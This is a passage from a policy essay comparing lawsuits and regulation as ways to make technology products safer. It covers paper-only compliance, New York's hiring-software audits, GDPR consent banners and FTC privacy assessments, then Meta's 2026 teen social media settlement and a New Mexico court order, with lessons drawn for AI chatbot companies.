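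Rose-Ackerman proposes that agencies regulate results, either by setting a performance standard and letting companies choose how to meet it, or by charging companies a fee that reflects the harm their products cause. A fee gives companies a continuing reason to improve safety, because each further injury they prevent saves them money. She thought a fee covering the full harm should replace ordinary lawsuits, since otherwise companies would pay twice and become too cautious. Both approaches require a reliable measure of harm. Without one, the agency has to prescribe particular features instead or, worse, ask for documents.

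### Is regulation more effective, or just easier to study?

The evidence that regulation reduces harm is stronger than the evidence that lawsuits do, partly because regulation is easier to study. An agency can choose firms at random and inspect them on a known date, and a vehicle standard takes effect in a particular model year. Lawsuits are not assigned at random, and every firm faces the threat of being sued at the same time, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

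The two sets of studies also measured different effects. Levine and colleagues measured what happened to firms after an inspector visited, while most malpractice studies measured the effect of weakening a threat of lawsuits that was already remote. Research on the threat of inspection is the closest regulatory equivalent to those malpractice studies, and its results are about as mixed as those for liability. On the liability side, lawsuits against particular companies are the closest equivalent to inspections. Galasso and Luo studied such lawsuits against device makers and got more encouraging results, but without random assignment.

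The California study supports the claim that direct contact with an enforcer makes a firm somewhat safer, but not the broader claim that regulators deter harm and courts do not. Regulators have an advantage because they can make such contact before anyone is hurt, and with firms that no victim would ever sue, though they may do so too rarely to matter. The best evidence for regulation therefore concerns routine inspection, which the FTC doesn't currently carry out at American chatbot companies.

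### What carries over to software

The finding about penalties is the one most likely to apply to AI developers, because it depends more on how companies respond to incentives than on what they make. The workplace research offers little support for a new chatbot law without testing or fines. Small fines probably won't help either, particularly against companies as large as Google.

The five-year improvement in California is less likely to carry over to AI products. Machine guards and airbags stay in place unless someone removes them, but a chatbot company may replace the underlying model within months, and safeguards that worked with the old model can fail with the new one. An agency would have to repeat its tests after each major update, preferably without notice, because a company that knows the test in advance can prepare for it. The findings on state borders also suggest that a company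 might install a safeguard only where the law requires it, which is easy with software because the same app can behave differently in California and Texas.

The biggest gap is the lack of injury records for people harmed by chatbots. Levine's team could use workers' compensation claims, which injured workers have a reason to file and insurers record. If a regulator made AI companies report injuries, the number of recorded cases would probably jump at first, as it did in the factories that OSHA fined for poor record-keeping, and critics could mistake better reporting for evidence that the rule had failed.

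An agency could supply some of the missing evidence by testing companion apps chosen at random, penalising those that fail, and later comparing all the tested apps with untested ones. But there are far fewer chatbot makers than Californian workplaces. Even with 409 firms in each group, the Californian study's estimate of the fall in injuries ranged from 2% to 18%. With 20 apps in each group, an effect of that size would almost certainly be impossible to distinguish from chance.

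## When companies comply on paper only

When regulators and courts lack injury records, they often judge a company by its policies, staff and paperwork. A company can have all of these without making anyone safer. The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how this happens in *Working Law* (2016), a book on American employers and civil rights law.

### How a policy becomes proof of compliance

Edelman's account starts with an ambiguous law, the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex but doesn't spell out how they must prevent discrimination. Employers leave that to personnel managers and lawyers, who tend to treat the law as a risk to the employer. They come to aim at not losing lawsuits, which is not quite the same as ending discrimination.

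Companies create measures that an outsider will recognise as a response to the law, such as an anti-discrimination policy, a grievance procedure or an equal-opportunity office. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) point out in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* that no employment discrimination statute explicitly requires these. Some of them work, but the office may have no authority to overrule a manager, and employees may be afraid to use the grievance procedure.

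Professional networks spread these measures as good practice until most large employers have them. Lawyers who defend employers then cite them in court. Most federal judges have led organisations or represented large ones, and many come to see such measures as the mark of a fair employer. Some accept them as evidence that no discrimination took place. At that point, employers have largely set the standard that courts apply to them. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of a law comes from the organisations it is supposed to control.

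### How often judges accept the policy

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. It counted a judge as deferring if the opinion treated a policy or procedure as evidence against discrimination without seriously examining whether it worked.

Trial judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the figure rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power or when the case depended on something they couldn't observe, such as the employer's motives.

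In one harassment case, *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer had a policy telling workers to report harassment to their immediate supervisor. The plaintiff's supervisor was the man she accused. The policy also included no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

In the cases Krieger and her colleagues studied, plaintiffs won at least part of their case 43% of the time. Each policy or procedure to which a judge deferred cut the odds of winning by about two-thirds, which would lower a 43% chance to about 20%. Deference hurt plaintiffs almost as much as a finding that the policy was adequate.

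The pop-up example assumed that a visible safeguard would halve a firm's chance of losing in court. The figures for employers are close to that, although they come from a different area of law and show only an association. Krieger and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that judges decided for the employer first and mentioned the policy afterwards. The association still held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and in cases where judges weren't allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour. But nobody had an independent measure of whether discrimination had occurred, so some of the employers with unexamined policies probably deserved to win.

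If chatbot cases follow the same pattern, it will probably affect negligence claims more than strict-liability claims, because a written safety policy or an advisory board is evidence of care but not of a sound product. However, American courts often blur the two kinds of claim when the complaint is about a product's design.

### Compliance programmes and privacy departments

Paperwork can also reduce liability outside employment law. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec listed several other fields where it does in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), including environmental, securities and health care law. US sentencing guidelines, for example, allow a lighter penalty for a convicted company that had an "effective" compliance programme, and a programme can count as effective even if it failed to prevent the offence.

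Krawiec reviewed existing research and found little evidence that codes of conduct and compliance programmes reduced misconduct. She thought this was because the outward signs of a good programme are easy to copy, while courts and regulators find it hard to tell whether one works, especially after the event. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy a programme and keep breaking it. Honest companies must also pay for the same programme to avoid looking careless. Krawiec thought most managers sincerely wanted to obey the law, so she objected to the legal system rewarding companies for having a programme, whether or not it worked.

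Ari Waldman, a legal scholar and sociologist, studied how such programmes operate inside technology companies. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, surveyed firms that sell compliance software, and attended industry conferences and webinars. For his later book, *Industry Unbound*, he did 125 interviews over about four years and sat in on product design meetings, according to Paul Ohm's review on Jotwell.

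Waldman found each of Edelman's steps in privacy law. The FTC requires "adequate" notice of how a company uses data but has never defined the word, so companies' privacy staff decide what it means. Several of the people he met said companies' risk programmes were mostly about the risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Vendors sell templates and checklists that turn the law's requirements into forms. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead", and added that the privacy team "didn't stop us from doing our work".

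Interviews like these can show how a hollow programme operates, but they can't establish how common such programmes are. Waldman found some of his interviewees through other interviewees, and he says that many privacy staff push hard for users. He also didn't measure whether users were worse off at companies with more checklists. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), the privacy lawyer Al Gidari disputed Waldman's conclusion, calling it false to conclude that companies' privacy assessments don't work. The evidence on two technology laws is firmer because outsiders could check each company's compliance.

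### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get yearly audits of certain automated hiring and promotion tools for race and sex bias. An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects or favours each group, and the employer must publish the results. If the tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

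The law therefore measures a result, which should make it harder to satisfy with paperwork. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The investigators found published audits from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to job applicants from 13.

Many of the other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so a company that says a recruiter makes the final choice can conclude that it has nothing to publish. Outsiders cannot tell such a company from one that is ignoring the law, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance".

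Almost all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a worse result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Even if an employer published a ratio of 0.5, this law wouldn't require it to stop using the tool, although the figure could help someone suing for discrimination. The fine for failing to comply is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

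The city's enforcement was also weak. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department relied on complaints and had received only two. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city seems to have missed problems that the auditors could find from much the same evidence, so the shortage of complaints was not the only reason enforcement was weak.

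### Consent banners in Europe

European privacy law requires websites to obtain valid consent before they track visitors for most advertising purposes, and most sites responded by adding a consent banner. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined banners on 680 popular British websites that used the five leading suppliers of consent software. Only 11.8% of the sites met the study's three minimum conditions: visitors had to consent by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be ticked in advance.

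Such details affect what visitors do. In a small experiment by the same team, removing the "reject" button from the first page of the banner raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Visitors still had a choice on paper, since they could refuse on a later page, but far fewer did.

A cookie banner can also fail in ways the visitor can't see. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, compared what visitors chose with what the software recorded. They found at least one suspected violation on 54% of the 560 websites they tested in detail. On 27 sites, the software recorded consent after the visitor had refused, which an inspector who looked only at the screen would have missed.

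One consent software supplier's design can spread to thousands of websites, which fits Edelman's account well. It also makes these suppliers an efficient target for a regulator, because correcting one supplier's default settings could correct many sites at once. The same would be true of a company that supplies its AI model to dozens of companion apps.

### Symbols that come from lawsuits

Lawsuits also produce paperwork, most visibly warnings. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of a danger, and adding another warning costs almost nothing. *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling* (Duke, Friedlin and Ryan, 2011) examined more than 5,600 American drug labels and found an average of about 70 side effects on each. One label listed 525. A patient can't easily pick out the few that matter from a list that long. FDA rules also govern drug labels,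 so fear of lawsuits only partly explains the long lists.

The equivalent for a chatbot is a line of text telling users that a character isn't real or that the app doesn't give medical advice. Like a helpline pop-up, it doesn't change the chatbot's replies, and a user who has spent months confiding in a character has probably stopped reading it. The text may still help the company argue that the user knew the risks.

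Courts can reject this kind of compliance. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American product-liability law, treats a warning as no substitute for a reasonably safe design. Under this approach, a company that could have made its product safer at a reasonable cost can't avoid liability just because it warned users. Whether companies change the product or only write disclaimers may therefore depend on which claims courts allow, because a company that faces only failure-to-warn claims has little reason to do more than warn.

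Reassuring documents can also mislead users. Waldman cites surveys by Joseph Turow and colleagues in which more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy doesn't share their information. But the company may disclose many paragraphs into the policy that it does. Parents who read that an app has a teen safety policy could make a similar mistake.

When a settlement is confidential, the company can announce that it has resolved the matter, but outsiders can't check whether it has changed anything. The secrecy often begins before the settlement. Reuters (2019), in *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids*, found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of the 115 biggest defective-product cases consolidated in federal courts over 20 years. Sealing may protect legitimate trade secrets and plaintiffs' privacy, but if other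 victims can't see the evidence, fewer of them will sue.

### Audits that rely on the company's word

A company negotiates the terms of an FTC consent order much as a defendant negotiates a settlement. Orders against Google and Facebook required an independent assessor to report on their privacy programmes every two years. Waldman explains that these assessments can rest on statements by the company's management, which also helps set the standards the assessor applies. In an ordinary audit, the assessor would examine evidence and reach its own conclusion.

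Google's first assessment covered October 2011 to April 2012. The assessor concluded that the company's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users. In the redacted version Waldman read, the evidence for one central finding was Google's own answers to the assessor's questions. In August 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had broken the same order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Some of that tracking took place during the period the assessor had approved.

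Facebook's case was larger. Its assessor, PwC, reported that the company's privacy controls had operated effectively in the two years to February 2017. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had repeatedly violated its order, including during those two years. Neither company admitted the charges. Both reports certified programmes that, by the FTC's account, had failed at their main task, and the companies chose and paid the assessors. This doesn't prove that the assessments were worthless, since an assessor can't catch everything.

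### When symbols harden into practice

A policy adopted only for appearances may still come to have real effects, because sympathetic employees can cite it when they argue with their managers and outsiders can enforce it. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, accepts that managers' versions of civil rights law can sometimes advance equality at work, although market pressures and the courts often prevent this.

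Companies first posted privacy policies voluntarily, largely to stave off regulation. The FTC then began to bring cases against companies that broke the promises in them, and these cases became the largest part of its privacy work. A chatbot company that publishes a safety commitment takes on a similar risk, since the FTC or a state attorney general can call the commitment deceptive if the product doesn't meet it. But a careful lawyer will respond by making the next commitment vaguer.

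Waldman also describes interviews by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan with leading chief privacy officers, several of whom saw the law as a minimum and themselves as stewards of customers' data. Ohm presents Waldman's book as a corrective to these "sunnier" findings. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed executives known as leaders in their field, while Waldman also interviewed the engineers who were supposed to carry out such executives' plans. Both accounts may therefore be accurate, since privacy staff can be sincere and still have little influence over the product.

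The best evidence that compliance structures can work again comes from employment. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades and compared the share of women and minorities in management before and after employers adopted various measures. Diversity training and networking programmes had little effect by themselves. Plans with goals, and staff or committees responsible for meeting them, raised the share. Training and networking also achieved more in workplaces that had made someone responsible. Employers who assigned responsibility may have been keener on change from the start, which would exaggerate the effect.

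In a companion study, *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (2006), Kalev and Dobbin compared lawsuits with government compliance reviews, in which officials examine an employer's practices and negotiate targets. The reviews changed the make-up of management more than lawsuits did, and the changes lasted longer. This is one of the few direct comparisons of lawsuits and regulation in any field. However, the reviews could include numerical goals, so the result is weak evidence about regulators who ask only for documents.

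### What makes compliance real

In the employment studies, the goals that worked were numerical, and someone was accountable for meeting them. A comparable measure for a chatbot might be the share of conversations about suicide in which it gives dangerous encouragement. Under a rule or court order limiting that share, a policy or pop-up would count toward compliance only if it lowered the share. Krieger and colleagues recommend the same approach to employment agencies, warning them not to urge employers to adopt policies without tangible measures of their effect.

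Companies can cheat on a numerical target too. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut pollution only while it was running. Independent researchers exposed the cheating by measuring emissions on the road. Someone testing a chatbot likewise needs access to the product in ordinary use, and preferably to records of real conversations with users' names removed. Unlike the FTC's assessors, the tester also shouldn't depend on the company for evidence or for the next contract.

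New York's law had a numerical measure and independent auditors but left companies to decide whether they had anything to publish. A regulator could fix this by requiring every employer above a certain size to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such tool. A false statement would then be a violation that officials could prove. Published audits would also help plaintiffs' lawyers and other companies' customers see which tools perform badly.

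Finally, a bad result has to cost the company more than fixing the problem would. In January 2022 France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing tracking took more clicks than accepting it. It gave them three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, with a further penalty of €100,000 each for every day of delay. Google began adding a "reject all" button in Europe that April. The consent experiment suggests that a button like this changes the choices of a substantial share of users, but it did not measure how much less Google tracked them. The CNIL could act quickly partly because anyone could count the clicks, and the danger in a chatbot's replies is much harder to see.

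Courts can apply the same conditions. Plaintiffs can use discovery to find out whether a safeguard reduced harm, and a judge can refuse to give the company credit for the safeguard until there is an answer. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), an employer defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing a rule against employing relatives. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman. A settlement can go further by requiring independent tests, public results and a payment for each failure. But the plaintiff has to bargain for those terms, and may have to accept less money to get them. Krieger and colleagues also suspect that the policies companies adopt in settlements prevent less discrimination than people commonly think.

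## Court-ordered and regulator-ordered changes to social media

American states have sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to teenagers, and few plaintiffs have as much bargaining power. Regulators in Britain and Australia have applied their own rules to Meta and its rivals. Social media is the closest large comparison for chatbots because courts and regulators have both tried to change the same apps to prevent much the same harm, including compulsive use and contact with sexual predators.

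### How the lawsuits got past Section 230

For years, social media companies defeated many lawsuits by citing Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs avoided this defense by suing over the design of the app. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a speeding car sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed because Snap could have made the filter safer without monitoring users' posts.

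New Mexico's attorney general took a similar approach in suing Meta, after state investigators posed online as a teenage girl. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the attorney general's complaint challenged how Meta designed and ran its products, and deliberately did not treat the company as a publisher.

In March 2026, the jury in this government lawsuit found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. Jurors counted the violations by estimating how many people under 18 used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. The penalty therefore depended on what Meta had told young people rather than on how many were harmed.

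A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a private suit by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. It awarded her $6 million, a trivial sum for either company. But thousands of suits by individuals and school districts are still pending, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), and suits against OpenAI now follow the same model.

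Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube settled with a Kentucky school district in May 2026, shortly before a trial intended as a test for 1,200 similar cases. The district had sought more than $60 million for a programme to counter social media's effects on its pupils. The companies did not disclose what they paid.

### What Meta agreed to

The other states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, almost three years after they filed it. Eight days later, Meta announced a settlement. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, the two sides had negotiated for more than two years but agreed on terms only after the trial began. That suggests the trial helped bring about the settlement, although James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media also credited a bill pending in California.

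*A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) counts 51 attorneys general in Meta's teen social media settlement, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Early reports counted 52. Meta will pay them up to $17.1 billion, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The $18 billion in many headlines includes a separate agreement with Texas. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

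The table lists the main changes for users under 18, as Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes them, and whether each is on by default.

| Change | On by default? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram | Yes | A parent can lift it, and direct messages are exempt |
| Block from midnight to 6 a.m. | Yes | Direct messages are exempt |
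| No push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. | Yes | Direct messages and safety alerts still arrive |
| Prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use | Yes | A teenager can ignore them |
| No like counts on posts | Yes | Other signs of popularity may remain |
| Feed without personalised recommendations | No | The teenager or a parent must choose it |
| No autoplay | No | The teenager or a parent must choose it |
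| No infinite scroll | Not included | The feed still never ends |

The time limits are on by default, and they should have the most effect on the heaviest users. A teenager who spends five hours a day on the apps would lose three, while one who spends an hour would lose none. But the changes that would make the apps less compelling from minute to minute are optional or missing. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the settlement does not change infinite scroll. The child-advocacy group Fairplay was disappointed that recommendation algorithms stay on by default.

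Meetali Jain, the lawyer in several of the Character.AI cases, thought the settlement relied too much on parents. Few parents have used Instagram's supervision tools, so most teenagers will probably get the optional protections only if they opt in themselves.

The limits work only if Meta knows who is under 18. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with set levels of accuracy. This is one of the stronger terms because an auditor can check Meta's accuracy against a number. However, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned that the settlement would subject all users to invasive age checks, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*.

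Even an accurate age check leaves some vulnerable teenagers exposed. The exemption for direct messages lets teenagers reach friends and family at night, but it also lets a predator who has already made contact keep messaging them. Meta has promised to make it harder for suspicious adults to find and contact teenagers, but that promise is less specific than the time limits.

The settlement's measurement requirements go well beyond those in the FTC's old privacy orders. Meta and a committee of up to six attorney-general offices must agree on an independent auditor, who can examine raw data, internal messages and Meta's systems, and can report concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

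The auditor's main task, however, is to check that Meta has carried out the terms. A time limit could work as promised without reducing teenagers' depression. Meta must also regularly evaluate how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences, which comes closer to measuring harm. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of technology-safety specialists, said the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore never see the figures.

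Most of the terms last ten years, which is very long for software. The audits end after five, so the states will then have much less information about whether the protections still work.

The guaranteed $12 billion doesn't give Meta a reason to reduce harm any further, because it owes the same amount whether teenagers' health improves or gets worse. Spread over ten years, the payment is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue ($201 billion, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*). Florida's attorney general, who did not join the settlement, called it "peanuts". The size of the payment may still deter other companies, but Meta's incentive to make the changes work now comes mainly from the auditor, the court and the private suits.

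### Paying states to bring in Meta's rivals

The states collect the remaining $5 billion or so only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make matching payments. Meta would then have to extend its own night-time block and tighten its daily limit.

Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. If so, binding the whole industry would be very useful. But the arrangement gives public officials a financial interest in imposing one company's preferred rules on its competitors. Keller called it a bounty and could find no precedent for it. By her figures, the average attorney general gets about $235 million now and could get $333 million in total.

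About a month after Meta's settlement, TikTok settled with Alabama's attorney general alone, on product commitments that Keller considers weak compared with Meta's. Alabama gets $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. Because Alabama had also joined the Meta settlement, it can gain both if TikTok accepts Meta's stricter rules and if other states accept TikTok's looser ones.

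Keller also objects that governments can use such settlements to obtain rules that the First Amendment's free speech protections would stop them from passing as laws. Users who would lose access have no real chance to challenge the terms. Supporters of the settlement could reply that Congress has failed to act for years and a judge approved it.

### What the New Mexico judge ordered

New Mexico stayed out of the settlement because it had already won its own order. After the jury's verdict, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial, without a jury, and ruled on 6 August 2026 that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that also covers factory pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million to treat the harm, according to Source NM.

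The *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court also limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. That averages three hours a day, which is looser than the settlement's two, but the order doesn't let parents lift the limit. Meta must also stop adults from messaging minors they aren't connected to, and stop recommending minors' accounts to those adults.

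The order goes further on AI than the settlement does. Meta must prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and prevent adults from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. Meta claimed to be surprised that teenagers misused its chatbots, although it had spent much of the trial describing how they evade its safety tools. Biedscheid concluded that Meta should have expected the misuse. The same reasoning would count against any chatbot company that relies on its terms of use to keep teenagers safe.

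New Mexico won the chatbot ban by taking its case to judgment. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino he had hoped the national settlement would include the ban too, but the 51 attorneys general who negotiated that settlement did not get it.

Biedscheid was much more cautious about the feed. He accepted that infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms contribute to compulsive use, but he did not restrict them. These features determine how users see other people's posts, so restricting them might violate Section 230 or the First Amendment. They are also standard across the industry, and he thought it unfair to restrict only the defendant. The case had got past Section 230 by challenging the product's design, but the law still limited which design changes the judge could order.

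He was just as cautious about age checks for younger children. A federal privacy law restricts the collection of data from children under 13, even to find out how old they are. He also expected strict checks on Meta alone to push children towards other apps. He therefore adopted weaker measures that Meta had proposed, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". He wrote that the real solutions lay with legislatures and government agencies, and gave the examples of Britain, the European Union and Australia, where parliaments had set the rules.

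One term requires Meta to improve its rate of detecting new images of child sexual abuse by at least 5% within the order's five years. If Meta now detects 60% of them and the 5% is relative, it would have to reach only 63%. Better detection is also only a step towards less abuse. But the state can prove a failure to meet this numerical target far more easily than a failure to promote well-being.

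The judge refused to appoint a monitor because the state's proposal was too vague about what the monitor would measure. Instead, Meta must file a public report on its compliance twice a year. This will give the public more information than it gets under the national settlement, though most of it will come from Meta itself.

The order may take a long time to help anyone. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that it applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new features. Meta said it would appeal, which Torrez expected to take "months, if not years". In April, Meta had threatened to withdraw its apps from the state, a threat that would be hard to make to 47 states at once.

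### How well Meta's voluntary changes worked

Parts of the settlement only require Meta to continue what it was already doing, such as making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. Meta had packaged many of these protections as Teen Accounts in September 2024, eleven months after the states sued. Biedscheid found that Meta had made "significant improvements" for adolescents during New Mexico's case, and he barred it for five years from weakening the required protections without the state's agreement or the court's permission.

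An outside test in 2025 was much less favourable. For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, the former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar and the university research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tried 47 of Instagram's safety tools on test accounts. Eight (17%) worked as advertised, 9 reduced harm but had limitations, and 30 (64%) were ineffective or no longer available.

Some failures were simple. Instagram blocked teenagers from searching for "skinny thighs", but Reuters got past the block by leaving out the space. The tools that worked included muting notifications at night and requiring a parent's approval to change certain settings. These are easier to build than tools that recognise harmful content, which may be why so much of the 2026 settlement consists of time limits and muted notifications.

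Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. Béjar is not a neutral tester, since he has testified against Meta in both New Mexico and Oakland, and groups campaigning for stricter rules helped publish the findings. But anyone with a test account can repeat this kind of test, as Reuters did. A bigger weakness is that the 17% figure counts every tool equally. Making accounts private by default may protect more teenagers than a dozen pop-ups, so the figure is a better measure of how reliable Meta's announcements were than of how much harm Meta prevented.

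The test is still a reason not to count announcements as fixes. Dozens of states were suing Meta, which gave it a strong reason to show that its tools worked, yet most of the tools tested did not.

### What British rules changed

Britain's children's code, issued under data-protection law, tells online services to give users under 18 strong privacy settings by default and not to use design tricks that weaken them. Companies had until September 2021 to comply. In the two months before the deadline, Instagram announced private accounts by default for new users under 16, TikTok said it would stop sending younger teenagers late-evening notifications, and YouTube said it would turn off autoplay by default for users under 18.

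These changes pass the default test and applied well beyond Britain. YouTube's change went further than the American settlement five years later, which only lets teenagers on Meta's apps turn autoplay off. Enforcing the code also cost less than three years of litigation, because the companies acted before the regulator had fined anyone under it.

In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024), Steve Wood counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced since 2017. The number peaked at 42 in 2021, the year of the deadline for complying with the British code. The timing suggests that the code may have caused many of the changes, but members of the US Congress were pressing the same companies that year. Wood had been a deputy commissioner at the regulator that wrote the code.

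Wood's study counts announcements, so it shows that companies changed their products, or said they had, but not that children came to less harm. Some of the Instagram tools that failed in 2025 would have looked like progress in such a count.

The Online Safety Act gives a second British regulator, Ofcom, broader powers, including fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Since July 2025, services have had to protect children from content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and to use effective age checks to keep them away from pornography. The clearest early effects concern pornography. Pornhub's owner said its British traffic had fallen by 77%. Daily use of virtual private networks, which can make a British user appear to be abroad, more than doubled within weeks, then partly fell.

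It is hard to tell from these figures how many children the Act has protected. Adults who dislike showing identification also use virtual private networks, and some visitors may have moved to sites that ignore the law. Pornhub's owner opposes this kind of age check, so it has an interest in showing that the checks drive visitors away. The figures suggest that the rule changed what people did online within weeks, but they provide little evidence about the recommendation systems at issue in the American lawsuits.

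### Australia's minimum age

Australia went much further, requiring the largest platforms from 10 December 2025 to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone under 16 from having an account. Companies that fail to do so face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. By mid-January 2026, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. According to TechRepublic, Meta had removed or restricted more than 750,000 by August 2026.

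The companies removed more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 16, so the law clearly affected them. But the removals don't prove that most under-16s left social media. A 14-year-old who loses accounts on Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, then reopens one with a false birth date, adds three removals to the official count but is still on social media. Others may keep watching videos without logging in.

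Some children get past age checks. Gioino mentions some who drew on facial hair to fool software that estimates age from a face. To find out how many under-age users remain, the regulator has to survey a representative sample of children and ask whether they have moved to apps that the law doesn't cover. It would also need to check whether their sleep, mental health and contact with strangers have improved relative to the trend before the law, since the purpose of removing accounts is to reduce harm.

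The same regulator has also sent legal notices to companion-chatbot companies.

### Comparing the courts with the regulators

Neither lawsuits nor regulation is reliably faster. American newspapers reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, and the states' settlement came five years later. Australia's minimum age took effect about a year after parliament passed it, but the British government first proposed what became the Online Safety Act in 2019, six years before the act's protections for children took effect. Most of the delay in regulation comes before the law passes, while in litigation it comes between the complaint and the trial, and again on appeal.

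Regulators have a clear advantage over lawsuits in that they can cover competing companies at once. The British and Australian rules applied to several large platforms on the same day. American states have to sue or settle with one company at a time, which has already produced different terms for Meta and TikTok. The judge in New Mexico also weakened his order because Meta's competitors weren't in court. A rule for the whole industry would have removed that reason for caution.

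An American legislature that tried to copy Australia's law or ban infinite scroll would also face the First Amendment, which Keller notes already bars many of the laws that state legislators propose. American regulators may therefore be able to achieve less than regulators in Britain and Australia, which have different constitutions. Meta, however, can agree to restrictions that a state might be unable to impose.

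Section 230 may be less of an obstacle in chatbot cases, because the replies come from the company's own product. Biedscheid banned romantic chatbot conversations with minors without the hesitation he showed over the feed. His order is only one ruling, though, and the First Amendment might still protect a chatbot's replies.

Neither lawsuits nor regulation consistently produced deeper changes. Australia's law goes furthest because it removes the whole product from younger teenagers, including anything they found useful. The Meta settlement limits time much more strictly than the British code did, but the code led YouTube to change a default that the settlement leaves optional. Recommendation algorithms still run by default for teenagers under both the settlement and the New Mexico order.

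Verification is poor for both lawsuits and regulation. The settlement's auditor has better access to Meta's data than any outside researcher, but the public may never see the results. The Australian regulator quickly published its count of removed accounts, but that count does not measure the effect on children. The most informative public check on Meta's safety tools came from researchers who used test accounts and were not working for a court or regulator.

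The New Mexico order could make such research easier. It requires Meta to keep its data library open to researchers and to let university review boards, rather than Meta, decide who qualifies.

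## What chatbot companies changed after they were sued

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products repeatedly while families, and later state attorneys general, were suing them, though no chatbot maker has yet gone through a trial like Meta's. The order of events rules out some explanations for these changes but usually leaves more than one.

### Character.AI's changes

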